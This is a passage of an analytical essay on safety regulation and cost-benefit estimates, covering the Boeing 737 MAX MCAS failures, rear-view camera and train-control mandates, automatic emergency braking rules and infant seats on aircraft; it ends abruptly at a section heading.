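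The grade depended on how quickly the pilots would react. The FAA assumed in its guidance that they would respond within four seconds, while Boeing judged that taking more than ten could be catastrophic. Boeing was therefore relying on the pilot to back up the sensor. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but did not change the grade or add the second sensor.

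Boeing also made the pilot's task harder. In March 2016 Teal and the programme's general manager approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a part failed. Within hours of the approval, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, and most pilots had never heard of the system they would have to counter. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Committee staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with its request to the FAA.

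A warning that the two sensors disagreed would have given the pilots a clue about what was wrong. Boeing had included one as a standard feature, but a software fault meant it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had also chosen an optional display, less than 20% of the fleet. Boeing found the fault in August 2017 and decided to wait until 2020 to fix it, when it planned to launch a larger model. Before the first crash, it delivered about 200 aircraft on which the warning did not work, and the manual it gave Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, described the warning as if it worked.

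### Boeing's staff as the FAA's inspectors

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates much of the work to employees of the manufacturer. Boeing paid these "authorized representatives", but they were supposed to act for the FAA. The arrangement has the same advantage that Shavell saw in leaving decisions to firms, since the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. But the regulator learns about a problem only if one of the manufacturer's employees reports it.

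Several of the representatives knew enough to stop the design. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failing. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty readings, but Boeing's test pilots discounted them. At least four knew about the ten-second reaction. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, though their silence did not always break a rule. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

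The people in charge at Boeing did not have all the facts either. Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. In 2016, another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot who kept countering MCAS might gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which is roughly what later happened on both flights.

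The FAA first did its own detailed review of MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash. The draft review found no breach of the regulations. Boeing and the FAA have cited this compliance in their defence, while the committee's staff took it as proof that the regulations were inadequate. The rule against single failures was sound, but it applied only if Boeing classified the failure as catastrophic.

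### Two flights

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a second-hand angle-of-attack sensor that a mechanic had just fitted. The sensor gave false readings, so MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but did not mention that the crew had switched off the stabiliser's power.

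The next morning the same aircraft left Jakarta as flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in six minutes, and the crash killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) cited the failure of a single sensor in both accidents as a reason to rewrite the law.

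The airlines shared some of the blame. Indonesian investigators found that photographs offered as proof of the sensor repair showed a different aircraft, and the captain of the Ethiopian flight had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator. But both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and designers expect sensors to fail sometimes.

### What the cheaper design saved, and what it cost

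In January 2020, while the fleet was still grounded, Boeing estimated the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. Its savings are harder to calculate because the single sensor was one of several decisions that kept the MAX similar to the old 737.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Discount to Southwest if the FAA had required simulator training | $200 million to $391 million |
| The same discount on all 3,600 or so MAXs on order in March 2017 | $3.6 billion |
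| Value of preventing 346 deaths at $14.2 million each | $4.9 billion |
| Extra cost of a new design over new engines, on the analyst's estimate | $7 billion |
| Cost of the crashes to Boeing by January 2020 | Nearly $19 billion |

The second row is hypothetical, since other airlines may not have had such a clause. The Justice Department arrived at a figure near the Southwest range. In 2021, when Boeing settled a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA, prosecutors based its $243.6 million fine on Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training.

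Boeing ended up paying almost four times the value of the lives lost, whereas Ford and GM could expect to pay for only part of the harm they caused. Most of Boeing's costs came from the grounding, which disrupted production and required compensation to airlines, rather than from damages to families. Southwest alone was reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded aircraft, or about $2.3 million a day in total. At that rate, its losses passed the largest possible contract discount in under six months.

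The prospect of such a loss may not have deterred Boeing because it thought a fatal failure so unlikely. Suppose that accepting simulator training and designing MCAS accordingly would have prevented both crashes. A company that cared only about profit would then have given up $391 million if it had put the chance of a $19 billion loss above about 2%. It would even have given a discount of $1 million on every aircraft ordered if it had put the chance above 19%. But Boeing had graded the failure as major, so on paper a fatal outcome was hardly possible. If it thought the chance was one in a million, the expected loss was $19,000, and doubling the damages would have raised that to $38,000.

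Investors did not expect the loss either, even after the first crash. Boeing's shares rose from $383 three weeks before the Lion Air crash to $440 nine days before the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

The rewards for speed, by contrast, were certain and came early. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options after the first flight in 2016 for keeping to the schedule. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimated that each MAX brought in $12 million to $15 million in profit, so a $1 million discount would have taken about a twelfth of that. Regulatory fines did little to offset these rewards. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle 13 FAA enforcement cases and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits were over $80 billion in the years when most of the violations took place.

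### What the 2020 Act changed

Because the threat of a loss had not prevented the flaw and the FAA had not caught it, Congress rewrote the rules for approval in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, gives the agency a say in which of their employees act on its behalf, and forbids managers to interfere with those employees. These are mostly rules about process, and they address the part of the MAX review that failed.

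The Act did not end delegation, and the FAA has been returning a different kind of authority to Boeing, the right to certify that each finished aircraft is fit to fly. The agency had taken over this work for the MAX in 2019. It began sharing the work with Boeing in alternate weeks in September 2025, as The Independent's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* explains. It handed over the rest for the MAX and the 787 in July 2026, according to a Vietnamese news report, Tiền Phong's *Chính thức cấp giấy 'khai sinh' máy bay Boeing 737 MAX 7*. These checks catch badly built aircraft, but they would not have caught MCAS, because the software on the aircraft that crashed was as Boeing had designed it.

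### The crew-alerting deadline

Congress also addressed the confusion in the two cockpits. A crew-alerting system shows faults on one display and ranks them, so that pilots facing several alarms know which to deal with first. Newly designed airliners have commonly had one since 1982. The MAX lacked one because Boeing had persuaded the FAA that adding it would cost too much.

The FAA ruled in July 2012 that the MAX differed enough from earlier 737s that it had to meet current standards, but the regulations let a manufacturer ask for an exception where compliance was "impractical". In slides from that June, Boeing staff planned to argue that the cost was "not commensurate with degree of safety improvement". They wanted the finance department's help on "how to structure our cost story", and they noted that the plan depended on convincing the FAA that the gain in safety was not overwhelming.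 The exception was therefore a cost-benefit test in which the company that would pay for compliance supplied the case against it.

An expert committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked a range of specialists whether the MAX would have been safer if it had gone through the tougher review for a wholly new aircraft, and each said it would not. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because treating the plane as an old design had let Boeing leave out modern alerts. The engineer's argument is stronger on crew alerting, though a new display alone would not have stopped MCAS from relying on one sensor.

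The 2020 Act barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after 27 December 2022 unless its alerting system met the current standard. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 were already certified. Boeing had expected approval of the smaller MAX 7 by the end of 2022, but neither it nor the larger MAX 10 was ready in time, and Congress lifted the deadline for both that December.

Boeing and its supporters argued that pilots would be safer with one common cockpit. An airline's crews may fly a MAX 8 one day and a MAX 10 the next, and a pilot who has learned to look for a warning in one place may lose time if it appears in another. This argument has some merit, because the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were joining thousands of 737s with the old alerts. A different cockpit would also have required more training, as Boeing had feared in 2012.

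Opponents, including the American Airlines pilots' union, replied that the 737 was the only Boeing airliner still in production without such a system. The NTSB had also warned after the crashes that several simultaneous alerts increase pilots' workload and make it harder to choose the right procedure. Another weakness in the case for a common cockpit is that each new version of the 737 adds to the number of pilots trained on the old alerts, which strengthens the case for keeping them in the next version.

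Congress lifted the deadline on the condition that every MAX receive two improvements. The first is an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which also estimates the angle from other data. The software can use this third value to identify which of two disagreeing sensors is wrong. The second is a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, which can distract a crew for an entire flight.

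The value of this exchange depends on which failures occur next. Under the original deadline, two models would have received a better alerting system, while the MAX 8 and MAX 9 would have stayed as they were. The replacement covers the whole fleet, including the model that crashed, but it mainly addresses faults like those of 2018 and 2019. A full crew-alerting system would also help with unforeseen combinations of failures.

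### Where the MAX stands in late 2026

The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 on 3 August, after requiring changes to its flight-control software, its crew alerts and an engine anti-ice system that could overheat. It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October. Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) lists the enhanced angle-of-attack sensor among the improvements the agency required before certification. Boeing describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the 2020 Act, though the Act's crew-alerting deadline no longer applies to it. According to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026), the company expects to begin deliveries in 2027, a decade after it unveiled the model.

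The older aircraft will take longer to upgrade. Boeing now feeds both sensors into MCAS and has stopped it from activating repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended the simulator training it had worked hard to avoid. It plans to extend the enhanced angle-of-attack system to the rest of the family, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). The deadlines in the 2022 amendment run from the certification of the MAX 10. New MAXs must have both improvements from October 2027, and airlines may not fly older ones without them after October 2029. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAXs by the end of September 2026, so most of the retrofitting falls in the next three years.

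## Rear-view cameras, train control and automatic braking

Congress set Boeing a deadline for better crew alerts and then lifted it. It has also ordered new safety equipment for cars and trains, and regulators had to publish estimates of what the equipment would cost and what harm it would prevent. Those estimates differ widely across three of the orders, which cover rear-view cameras, a system that stops a train when its driver misses a signal, and brakes that a car applies by itself to avoid a crash.

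| Rule | Estimated cost | Estimated benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-view cameras (2014) | $546 million to $620 million a year | $265 million to $396 million a year | 49 to 71 cents |
| Positive train control (2010) | $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years | $440 million to $674 million over 20 years | About 5 cents |
| Automatic emergency braking (2024) | $354 million a year | $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion a year | About $20 |

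The first two failed the cost-benefit test and are now in force. The third passed easily, and carmakers took it to court.

### A child behind the car

In 2002 Greg Gulbransen, a doctor, backed his car over his two-year-old son Cameron in the family's driveway. He then campaigned for a federal rule, according to Kids and Car Safety's *Vehicle incidents are the #1 killer of children in the United States*. In 2008 Congress passed an Act, named after Cameron, that required NHTSA to widen the area drivers can see behind them. The regulations were due by February 2011, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Finalizes Rule Requiring New Vehicles to Possess Rear Visibility Technology*. NHTSA proposed a rule in 2010 but delayed the final version several times. Gulbransen and a group of safety organisations sued in September 2013. NHTSA issued the rule on 31 March 2014, the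 day before an appeals court was due to hear the case, and gave carmakers until May 2018 to comply fully.

NHTSA set out its reasoning in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014). Reversing vehicles hit and killed an average of 267 people a year and injured 15,000. Of those killed by cars and other light vehicles, 31% were under five and 26% were 70 or older. A camera would cost $43 to $45 for a car with a suitable screen and $132 to $142 for one without. NHTSA expected cameras to prevent 28% to 33% of the crashes, which would save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle on the road had one, in about 2054.

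Most of those lives would have been saved without the rule, because carmakers were already fitting cameras. NHTSA projected that 73% of new vehicles would have them by 2018 without a mandate. The rule would add cameras to the other 27% and save 13 to 15 lives a year. NHTSA also tested the assumption that half of the recent growth in cameras had come from carmakers anticipating the rule. This raised the benefits credited to Congress and the agency to as much as $595 million a year, but it also raised the costs to as much as $924 million, so the costs still exceeded the benefits.

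The net cost was $15.9 million to $26.3 million per equivalent life saved, a measure that counts injuries as fractions of a death. The Department of Transportation then valued a statistical life at about $9 million. NHTSA gave several reasons for going ahead that it could not express in dollars. Small children cannot understand the danger or protect themselves, and most people place a high value on protecting them. The driver is often a parent or carer, and the agency thought this inflicted an "exceptionally high emotional cost" on the family. NHTSA also had little choice, because the Act required a rule and did not let the agency exempt any type of covered vehicle.

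Costs exceeded benefits by $161 million to $315 million a year, so the unpriced reasons had to be worth that much to justify the rule. Spread over 13 to 15 deaths, that is roughly $11 million to $24 million per death, on top of the ordinary value of a life. Doubling the value of a child's life, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission later did for household goods, would not have closed the gap. If 31% of all the benefits went to children under five and NHTSA had doubled that share, its highest benefit estimate would have risen from $396 million to about $519 million, still less than the lowest cost estimate. A parent's grief at having killed a child may well be worth the rest, but there is no wage or price from which to derive a figure.

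NHTSA tested two cheaper devices that might have avoided the problem. Drivers with parking sensors generally ignored the warning sound, or paused and then kept reversing. Extra mirrors showed an image that was too small and distorted. NHTSA therefore required that drivers see an image of a 10-by-20-foot area behind the vehicle, but let manufacturers choose how to produce it. The rule thus mixes a design standard with a performance standard, and NHTSA argued that no clear line separates the two.

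### Screens, parking and the price of a camera

The estimate depended heavily on how many cars would have a dashboard screen. About 4.3 million new vehicles would have lacked cameras in 2018, and NHTSA's total implies an average cost of at least $126 for each, so the agency must have expected few of them to have a usable screen. If they had all had one, adding cameras at $45 each would have cost about $194 million a year, and the rule would have passed the test even on the lowest estimate of its benefits. Screens have since become almost universal in new cars, because buyers want maps and music on them, though the camera rule also gave carmakers a reason to fit them. Whether the rule passes the test therefore depends on how much of the cost of screens counts as a cost of the rule, which is a matter of judgement.

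NHTSA's estimates of both cost and lives saved fell before the rule was final. In 2010 it expected a full system to cost $159 to $203 and cameras to save 95 to 112 lives a year across the whole fleet. By 2014 it had lowered the cost to $132 to $142, after its engineers took systems apart to price each component and allowed for savings from larger production. It also cut its estimate of lives saved by more than a third, based on better crash data and new tests with drivers. The price since 2018 is hard to establish because carmakers rarely publish what they pay for parts.

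NHTSA's analysis also left out the convenience of parking with a camera, which owners plainly value, although it counted the dents that a camera prevents. The annual shortfall comes to $37 to $73 for each of the 4.3 million vehicles, so the rule would break even if the convenience were worth that much to the owner over the life of the car. This is plausible for people who like cameras, but the remaining 27% of vehicles would have gone disproportionately to buyers who cared least about having one or were buying the cheapest car they could.

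### What the cameras did

*Effects of rearview cameras and rear parking sensors on police-reported backing crashes* (Cicchino, 2017) compared cars of the same model with and without an optional camera in 22 states. Those with cameras had 17% fewer backing crashes per insured year. That is little more than half the effectiveness NHTSA had assumed, but NHTSA's figure was for cars hitting people, whereas police-reported backing crashes also include collisions with other vehicles. Cicchino adjusted for other influences on crash risk, though drivers who pay extra for a camera may still differ from those who don't.

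Driver behaviour partly explains the modest effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Backup cameras haven't stopped drivers from backing into stuff* (2016) reported safety campaigners' concern that some people watch the screen and stop checking their mirrors or looking round. Automatic braking does not depend on the driver's attention. *Park assist helps drivers avoid backing crashes*, from IIHS, the insurers' research institute where Cicchino works, reports that a camera combined with sensors and automatic rear braking cut backing crashes by more than 75%. The mandate therefore made cameras universal when a better technology was about to overtake them, although it did not stop carmakers from adding that technology.

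Evidence on deaths is much weaker. HealthDay's *Backup Cameras Save Kids' Lives, Study Says* reported a 78% fall in deaths of young children from reversing cars after the 2018 mandate. The researchers, from UTHealth Houston, presented the result at a paediatrics conference. According to OrthoAtlanta's copy of the story, they identified 71 injured children over 14 years. Since most injured children survive, the 78% figure is probably based on only a few deaths.

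National figures have a similar weakness. NHTSA's *Non-Traffic Surveillance* (2024) covers crashes in driveways, car parks and other places off the public road.

| People outside vehicles, off public roads | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killed by backing vehicles | 327 | 192 | 305 | 256 | 234 |
| Injured by backing vehicles | 13,362 | 11,019 | 10,825 | 8,019 | 7,157 |
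| Injured by forward-moving vehicles | 13,992 | 13,643 | 14,774 | 10,114 | 10,348 |

No state keeps a complete record of these deaths, so NHTSA scales up the ones it finds. In 2021 it multiplied each by about 12, so the figure of 234 rests on about 19 recorded deaths. The effect of a rule expected to save 13 to 15 lives a year, and only after decades, would not show up in such data.

The injury figures are more informative. Injuries from backing vehicles fell by 46% in four years, while injuries from vehicles moving forward, which a rear camera cannot affect, fell by 26%. The pandemic probably explains much of the decline common to both. Relative to forward-moving injuries, backing injuries fell by about 28%. This is encouraging, but larger than cameras alone would be expected to produce. Even if every car sold in those four years had a camera and none of the scrapped ones did, only about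 a quarter of the fleet would have gained cameras. At the effectiveness NHTSA assumed, that would reduce backing injuries by less than 10%. Something else must have contributed, or the estimates are noisy.

The advance estimate for cameras was most reliable on the price of the part, which engineers could measure by taking one apart. It was less reliable on how drivers would behave and on what carmakers would have done without a rule, and the number of lives saved depends on both.

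### Five weeks after Chatsworth

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, a district of Los Angeles, ran past a red signal and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The commuter train's driver had been sending text messages. Less than five weeks later, on 16 October, President Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which required positive train control by the end of 2015. BLET (2010), the locomotive drivers' union, welcomed the regulations and explained that the mandate applied to lines that carry passengers or highly toxic freight.

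A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position and speed and receives signals and speed limits by radio. It continually calculates the train's stopping distance and applies the brakes if the driver fails to brake in time. The system has to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, movement through a switch left in the wrong position, and entry into a stretch of track where people are working.

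The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, had supported the technology for years. According to its *Positive Train Control Systems* (2012), it had also repeatedly expressed reservations about an immediate mandate. When it had to write the rule, it estimated costs at about twenty times the safety benefits. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, reported that finding and noted that railroads might later gain some business benefits, such as more efficient use of their tracks. The FRA (2010) described the Act as a decision by Congress that safety warranted the systems "despite the implementation costs".

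Ellig, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University that is often critical of regulation, found no analysis of the benefits, costs or alternatives in Congress's hearings and committee reports. The Mercatus Center's *Positive Train Control* also criticized the FRA's argument that some railroads' voluntary adoption showed that train control was good for business. If it was, the paper argued, railroads should not need a law to make them adopt it. One answer is that the system works only if everyone has it, because American railroads run over one another's tracks and a locomotive without the equipment gets no protection on a line that has it. This explains why voluntary adoption might be slow, but it does not justify a mandate that costs twenty times its safety benefits.

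Even if the FRA undervalued deaths, as Ford's analysts did, that would not explain why the costs exceeded the benefits. The FRA used about $6 million for each death. If it had used today's $14.2 million and left the costs at their old level, the costs would still have been more than eight times the benefits. The NTSB, which had urged train control for decades, counted 154 accidents since 1969 that the technology would have prevented. They killed more than 300 people, or about six a year.

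Supporters could reply that past accidents are a poor guide to how bad the worst one could be. In 2005 a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a misaligned switch and released chlorine gas, which killed nine people. The same accident in the middle of a city could kill hundreds or thousands. But at $6 million a death, train control would have to prevent at least 1,500 further deaths over 20 years to close the gap between its costs and benefits. Supporters who make this argument have to believe that a disaster on that scale was close to certain without the mandate.

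### Deaths while the railroads installed it

The railroads did not meet the deadline. They had to equip thousands of locomotives, obtain radio spectrum, put up antennas along the lines and make the systems of different companies work together. In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed extensions to the end of 2020 for railroads that had made enough progress. The systems were running on all the required lines by December 2020.

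Four passenger-train accidents in the meantime killed 17 people.

| Accident | Deaths | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Bronx, December 2013 | 4 | Train took a 30 mph curve at 82 mph |
| Philadelphia, May 2015 | 8 | Train took a 50 mph curve at 106 mph |
| DuPont, Washington, December 2017 | 3 | Train took a 30 mph curve at 78 mph |
| Cayce, South Carolina, February 2018 | 2 | A misaligned switch sent the train into a parked freight train |

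Twelve of the 17 died before the original deadline, so the extension did not cause their deaths. The other five might have lived if the railroads had finished on time. Train crews also died in freight collisions during these years. At Cayce, workers had left the switch in the wrong position, and the signals were off because the railroad was installing the train control equipment that the mandate required. People cite this accident as one of the reasons for the mandate.

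Nobody can yet test the predicted benefits properly, because preventable deaths average only six a year and the worst accidents are far apart, so several quiet years since 2020 are weak evidence. The costs are easier to check. Freight and commuter railroads spent about $15 billion on installation, according to their trade associations. The FRA had estimated $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion for installation and 20 years of maintenance, but in discounted 2009 dollars, which makes the gap look larger than it is. If anything, the FRA's estimate was too low, and no plausible correction would reverse its conclusion.

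### What else the money could have bought

The FRA's figures imply that train control costs about $120 million for each death prevented, or the equivalent in injuries and damage. At that rate, $10 billion would save about 80 lives. At the camera rule's rate, the same sum would save between 380 and 630, though that rule also failed the cost-benefit test.

The money could also have gone to other rail safety measures. More than 200 people a year die at road-rail crossings in the United States, many times the number that train control could save. Tens of thousands of public crossings have neither lights nor gates, and installing them typically costs a few hundred thousand dollars per crossing. At $300,000 each, $10 billion would equip about 33,000 crossings. Most of the busiest crossings already have gates, so each further set would prevent fewer deaths than the last, but the programme could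 stop when the return became too low.

Two of the accidents also suggest a much cheaper way to get part of the benefit. The tracks at the Bronx and Philadelphia curves already had an older signalling system that could force a train to slow down, but the railroads had not set it to do so for trains travelling in the direction of the ones that crashed. The two crashes killed twelve people, and within days of each, the railroad made the change that would have prevented it. If Congress or the FRA had ordered railroads in 2008 to find every sharp drop in the speed limit and enforce it with their existing equipment, they could have protected those curves years earlier at little cost. Chatsworth would have needed something else, because the train there passed a red signal on a line without such equipment.

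Congress did not have $10 billion to spend as it liked, which limits all these comparisons. Most of the money belonged to private railroads, and without the mandate they would have spent it on track or locomotives, or paid it to shareholders. A crossing programme of that size would have required a new tax or a different mandate, and the collision that killed 25 people that September had created political pressure for train control rather than for safer crossings. The mandate still has a cost to the public, because shippers and passengers pay much of the railroads' bill in higher rates and fares, and some of them may move to the roads, which are more dangerous.

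Train control is the clearest case of an advance estimate that deserved more trust than it received. Even if the FRA's estimate had been off by a factor of five, the system would still have cost more than it was worth.

### Brakes that act before the driver

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect a vehicle or pedestrian ahead and applies the brakes if the driver does not. Most carmakers agreed in 2016 to make a basic version standard equipment, and nearly all new cars now have one. Congress told the Department of Transportation in 2021 to set a minimum standard, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127.

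The standard requires much more than most cars could do. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle and 45 for a pedestrian, though it need not avoid the collision at those speeds. NHTSA gave large manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. It estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year at a cost of $354 million, or about $23 per car.

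The cost was so low because NHTSA assumed that most cars already had the necessary sensors and that carmakers could meet the standard mainly by improving the software. Carmakers disputed this. But the benefits were more than 17 times the cost, so the standard would have been justified even at about $400 a car.

The dispute that could defeat the rule is over whether the technology works well enough. The speed requirement makes this harder because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A car braking hard on a dry road needs about 23 feet to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 143 feet from 62. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, the car has to start braking 0.6 seconds before it would hit at the lower speed and 1.6 seconds before at the higher one. (In the fastest tests the driver has begun to brake, but not hard enough.) In that extra second, an attentive driver may be about to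 change lanes, or the object may turn out to be a shadow or a sign beside a bend. A system that brakes earlier will therefore brake unnecessarily more often, and a car that brakes hard may be hit from behind.

The rule also leaves no room for small failures. A car that slows from 62 to 10 miles per hour before touching the one in front has lost 97% of its kinetic energy, and its occupants will probably escape serious injury, but it fails the test. Carmakers had asked NHTSA to require a large reduction in speed, rather than no contact, at higher speeds. Part of their problem is that even a rare failure becomes likely over many tests. If a car avoids contact 98% of the time and the government runs 50 tests, its chance of passing them all is 0.98^50, or 36%. To have a 95% chance, it must avoid contact 99.9% of the time. Nearly all of the lives saved come from reaching 98%, but the difficulty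 lies in getting from there to 99.9%. The no-contact rule does give NHTSA a test whose result nobody can dispute.

### The carmakers' lawsuit and the proposed delay

The industry's lobby group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider. In November 2024, the agency made small changes and rejected the rest of the request. John Bozzella, the group's president, called this a "disastrous decision" that would make cars more expensive without really improving safety. On 17 January, three days before the change of administration, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule.

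Consumer groups thought that NHTSA had already answered the objection. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* argued that the agency had shown the standard to be feasible and had given carmakers five years to meet it. In NHTSA's trials, a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid, a mass-market car, had met the requirements for avoiding another vehicle. This proves that a carmaker can build such a car, but not that every manufacturer can do it on every model, in the dark, with enough margin to certify millions of vehicles.

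In February 2025 the new administration asked the court to put the case on hold while it reviewed the rule, and the case has not moved since. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces this as an extension, but the proposal is open for 60 days of public comment, and the 2029 deadline remains the law until the agency adopts a final rule. NHTSA says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In its preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency has also asked for data on false braking and on whether the standard is practicable, which suggests that the requirements themselves could change.

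Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and said it "further imperils" road users, as Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that one model year of cars that meet the standard would prevent about 360 deaths over its lifetime. On that estimate, losing two model years would lead to about 720 more deaths. The true figure is probably lower, because carmakers will keep improving their systems and many cars will come close to the standard before they have to meet it. And if manufacturers could not have met the 2029 deadline, some of those deaths would have happened even without the delay.

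A ratio of twenty to one is therefore less conclusive than it seems. The agency's estimate was robust to large errors in the price, but the agency had assumed that carmakers could meet the standard on time, and by 2026 it doubted this.

### Why the deadlines moved

All three mandates ran late, which the estimates of costs and benefits did not predict. NHTSA missed its own deadline for the camera rule, and only a lawsuit seems to have ended the delay. With train control and automatic braking, the companies had difficulty complying, and the legal penalty was too severe to use. In 2015 several large railroads warned that from January they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals on lines without working train control, because doing so would be illegal. That would have stranded commuters and cut off chlorine supplies to water-treatment plants, so Congress postponed the deadline two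 months before it took effect. NHTSA now fears a similar problem with automatic braking. Land Line, a magazine for truckers, quotes the agency's concern that manufacturers may be unable to certify some vehicles, which would therefore be "prohibited from sale".

Companies that expect the government to relax a deadline have less reason to hurry, and those that spent money to meet it get nothing in return. Boeing's crew-alerting deadline had the same flaw, since enforcing it would have kept two new models out of service.

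NHTSA phased in the camera rule. Each large manufacturer had to fit cameras in 10% of its vehicles from May 2016, 40% a year later and all of them in 2018. For the first two years the cameras had to meet only the field-of-view requirement, and requirements such as image size and durability were left until the end of the phase-in. Most carmakers were already close to those percentages. NHTSA could phase in automatic braking in a similar way, by requiring cars to avoid contact at lower speeds in 2029 and at 62 miles per hour two years later. Many cars can already meet the lower-speed requirement, and the agency would learn how often they brake unnecessarily before it required them to avoid contact at motorway speeds.

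## Child seats on aircraft and nuclear shutdowns: when a stricter measure may cost lives

The main complaint against the camera and train-control rules was that they wasted money. A costly rule can also cause more deaths than it prevents, if it raises the price of an activity and people switch to a more dangerous one. This is the strongest argument against overriding a cheaper choice, because it applies even for someone who refuses to put a price on a life.

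### Babies on laps

In July 1989 United Airlines flight 232 lost its hydraulic controls and crashed at Sioux City, Iowa. Four small children on board had no seats of their own. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) recounts that their parents followed instructions to hold them on the cabin floor, but three could not keep hold. A 23-month-old died, and an 11-month-old survived because another passenger heard her crying and went back into the wreck.

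American rules require a seat and belt for everyone aged two or over but let a younger child fly on an adult's lap. The custom dates from the 1920s, when aircraft seats could not restrain an infant properly. The NTSB, which investigates accidents but cannot write rules, has asked the FAA since 1979 to require restraints for these children. The FAA agrees that a baby is safer in a seat but has declined to require one because it expects some families facing an extra fare to drive instead. An early paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the same argument and gave a death rate per mile at least 30 times higher on the road than on scheduled airlines.

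### What a seat rule would save

Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, estimated how many deaths a rule requiring child seats on aircraft could prevent. They used American air crash records from 1982 to 2001 and, where these provided too little evidence, data on children in car crashes.

| Step | Number a year |
|---|---|
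| Flights taken by children under two | 6.5 million |
| Deaths among them at the average passenger's risk | 1.8 |
| Share of those deaths in crashes that somebody survived (30%) | 0.54 |
| Deaths if every child sat in a restraint (half the average risk) | 0.27 |
| Deaths if every child sat on a lap (2.5 times the risk in a restraint) | 0.68 |
| Deaths prevented by a seat rule | 0.4 |

Varying the two assumptions about relative risk moved the answer between 0.05 and 1.6 deaths a year.

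They then asked how many families would have to switch to driving to cancel this gain. They assumed that a family of three would drive an extra 300 miles for each flight it gave up, and that the driver would be about 30, sober and often on an interstate highway, with 30% of the average risk per mile. These inputs imply about 2 deaths per million such drives, compared with 0.8 per million flights for the same three people. If every family with a baby drove, about 7.5 more people would die each year, so the rule would do net harm once 5.4% of these families switched.

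That threshold rises to about 13% if the average drive is 200 miles, and falls to about 1% if the parents are no safer than other drivers. Newman and colleagues thought the threshold was unlikely to exceed 15%. They did not estimate how many families would switch to driving, but the FAA had predicted about 20% in 1995.

The rule looks like poor value even if no family switches to driving. Each dollar it adds to the cost of a round trip adds $6.4 million to the cost of preventing one death. At $200 a trip, preventing one death would cost $1.3 billion, about ten times as much as with train control. The Department of Transportation currently values preventing a death at $14.2 million, so the rule would be worth having only if a baby's seat cost no more than about $2.20 per round trip.

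### The regulator against the investigators

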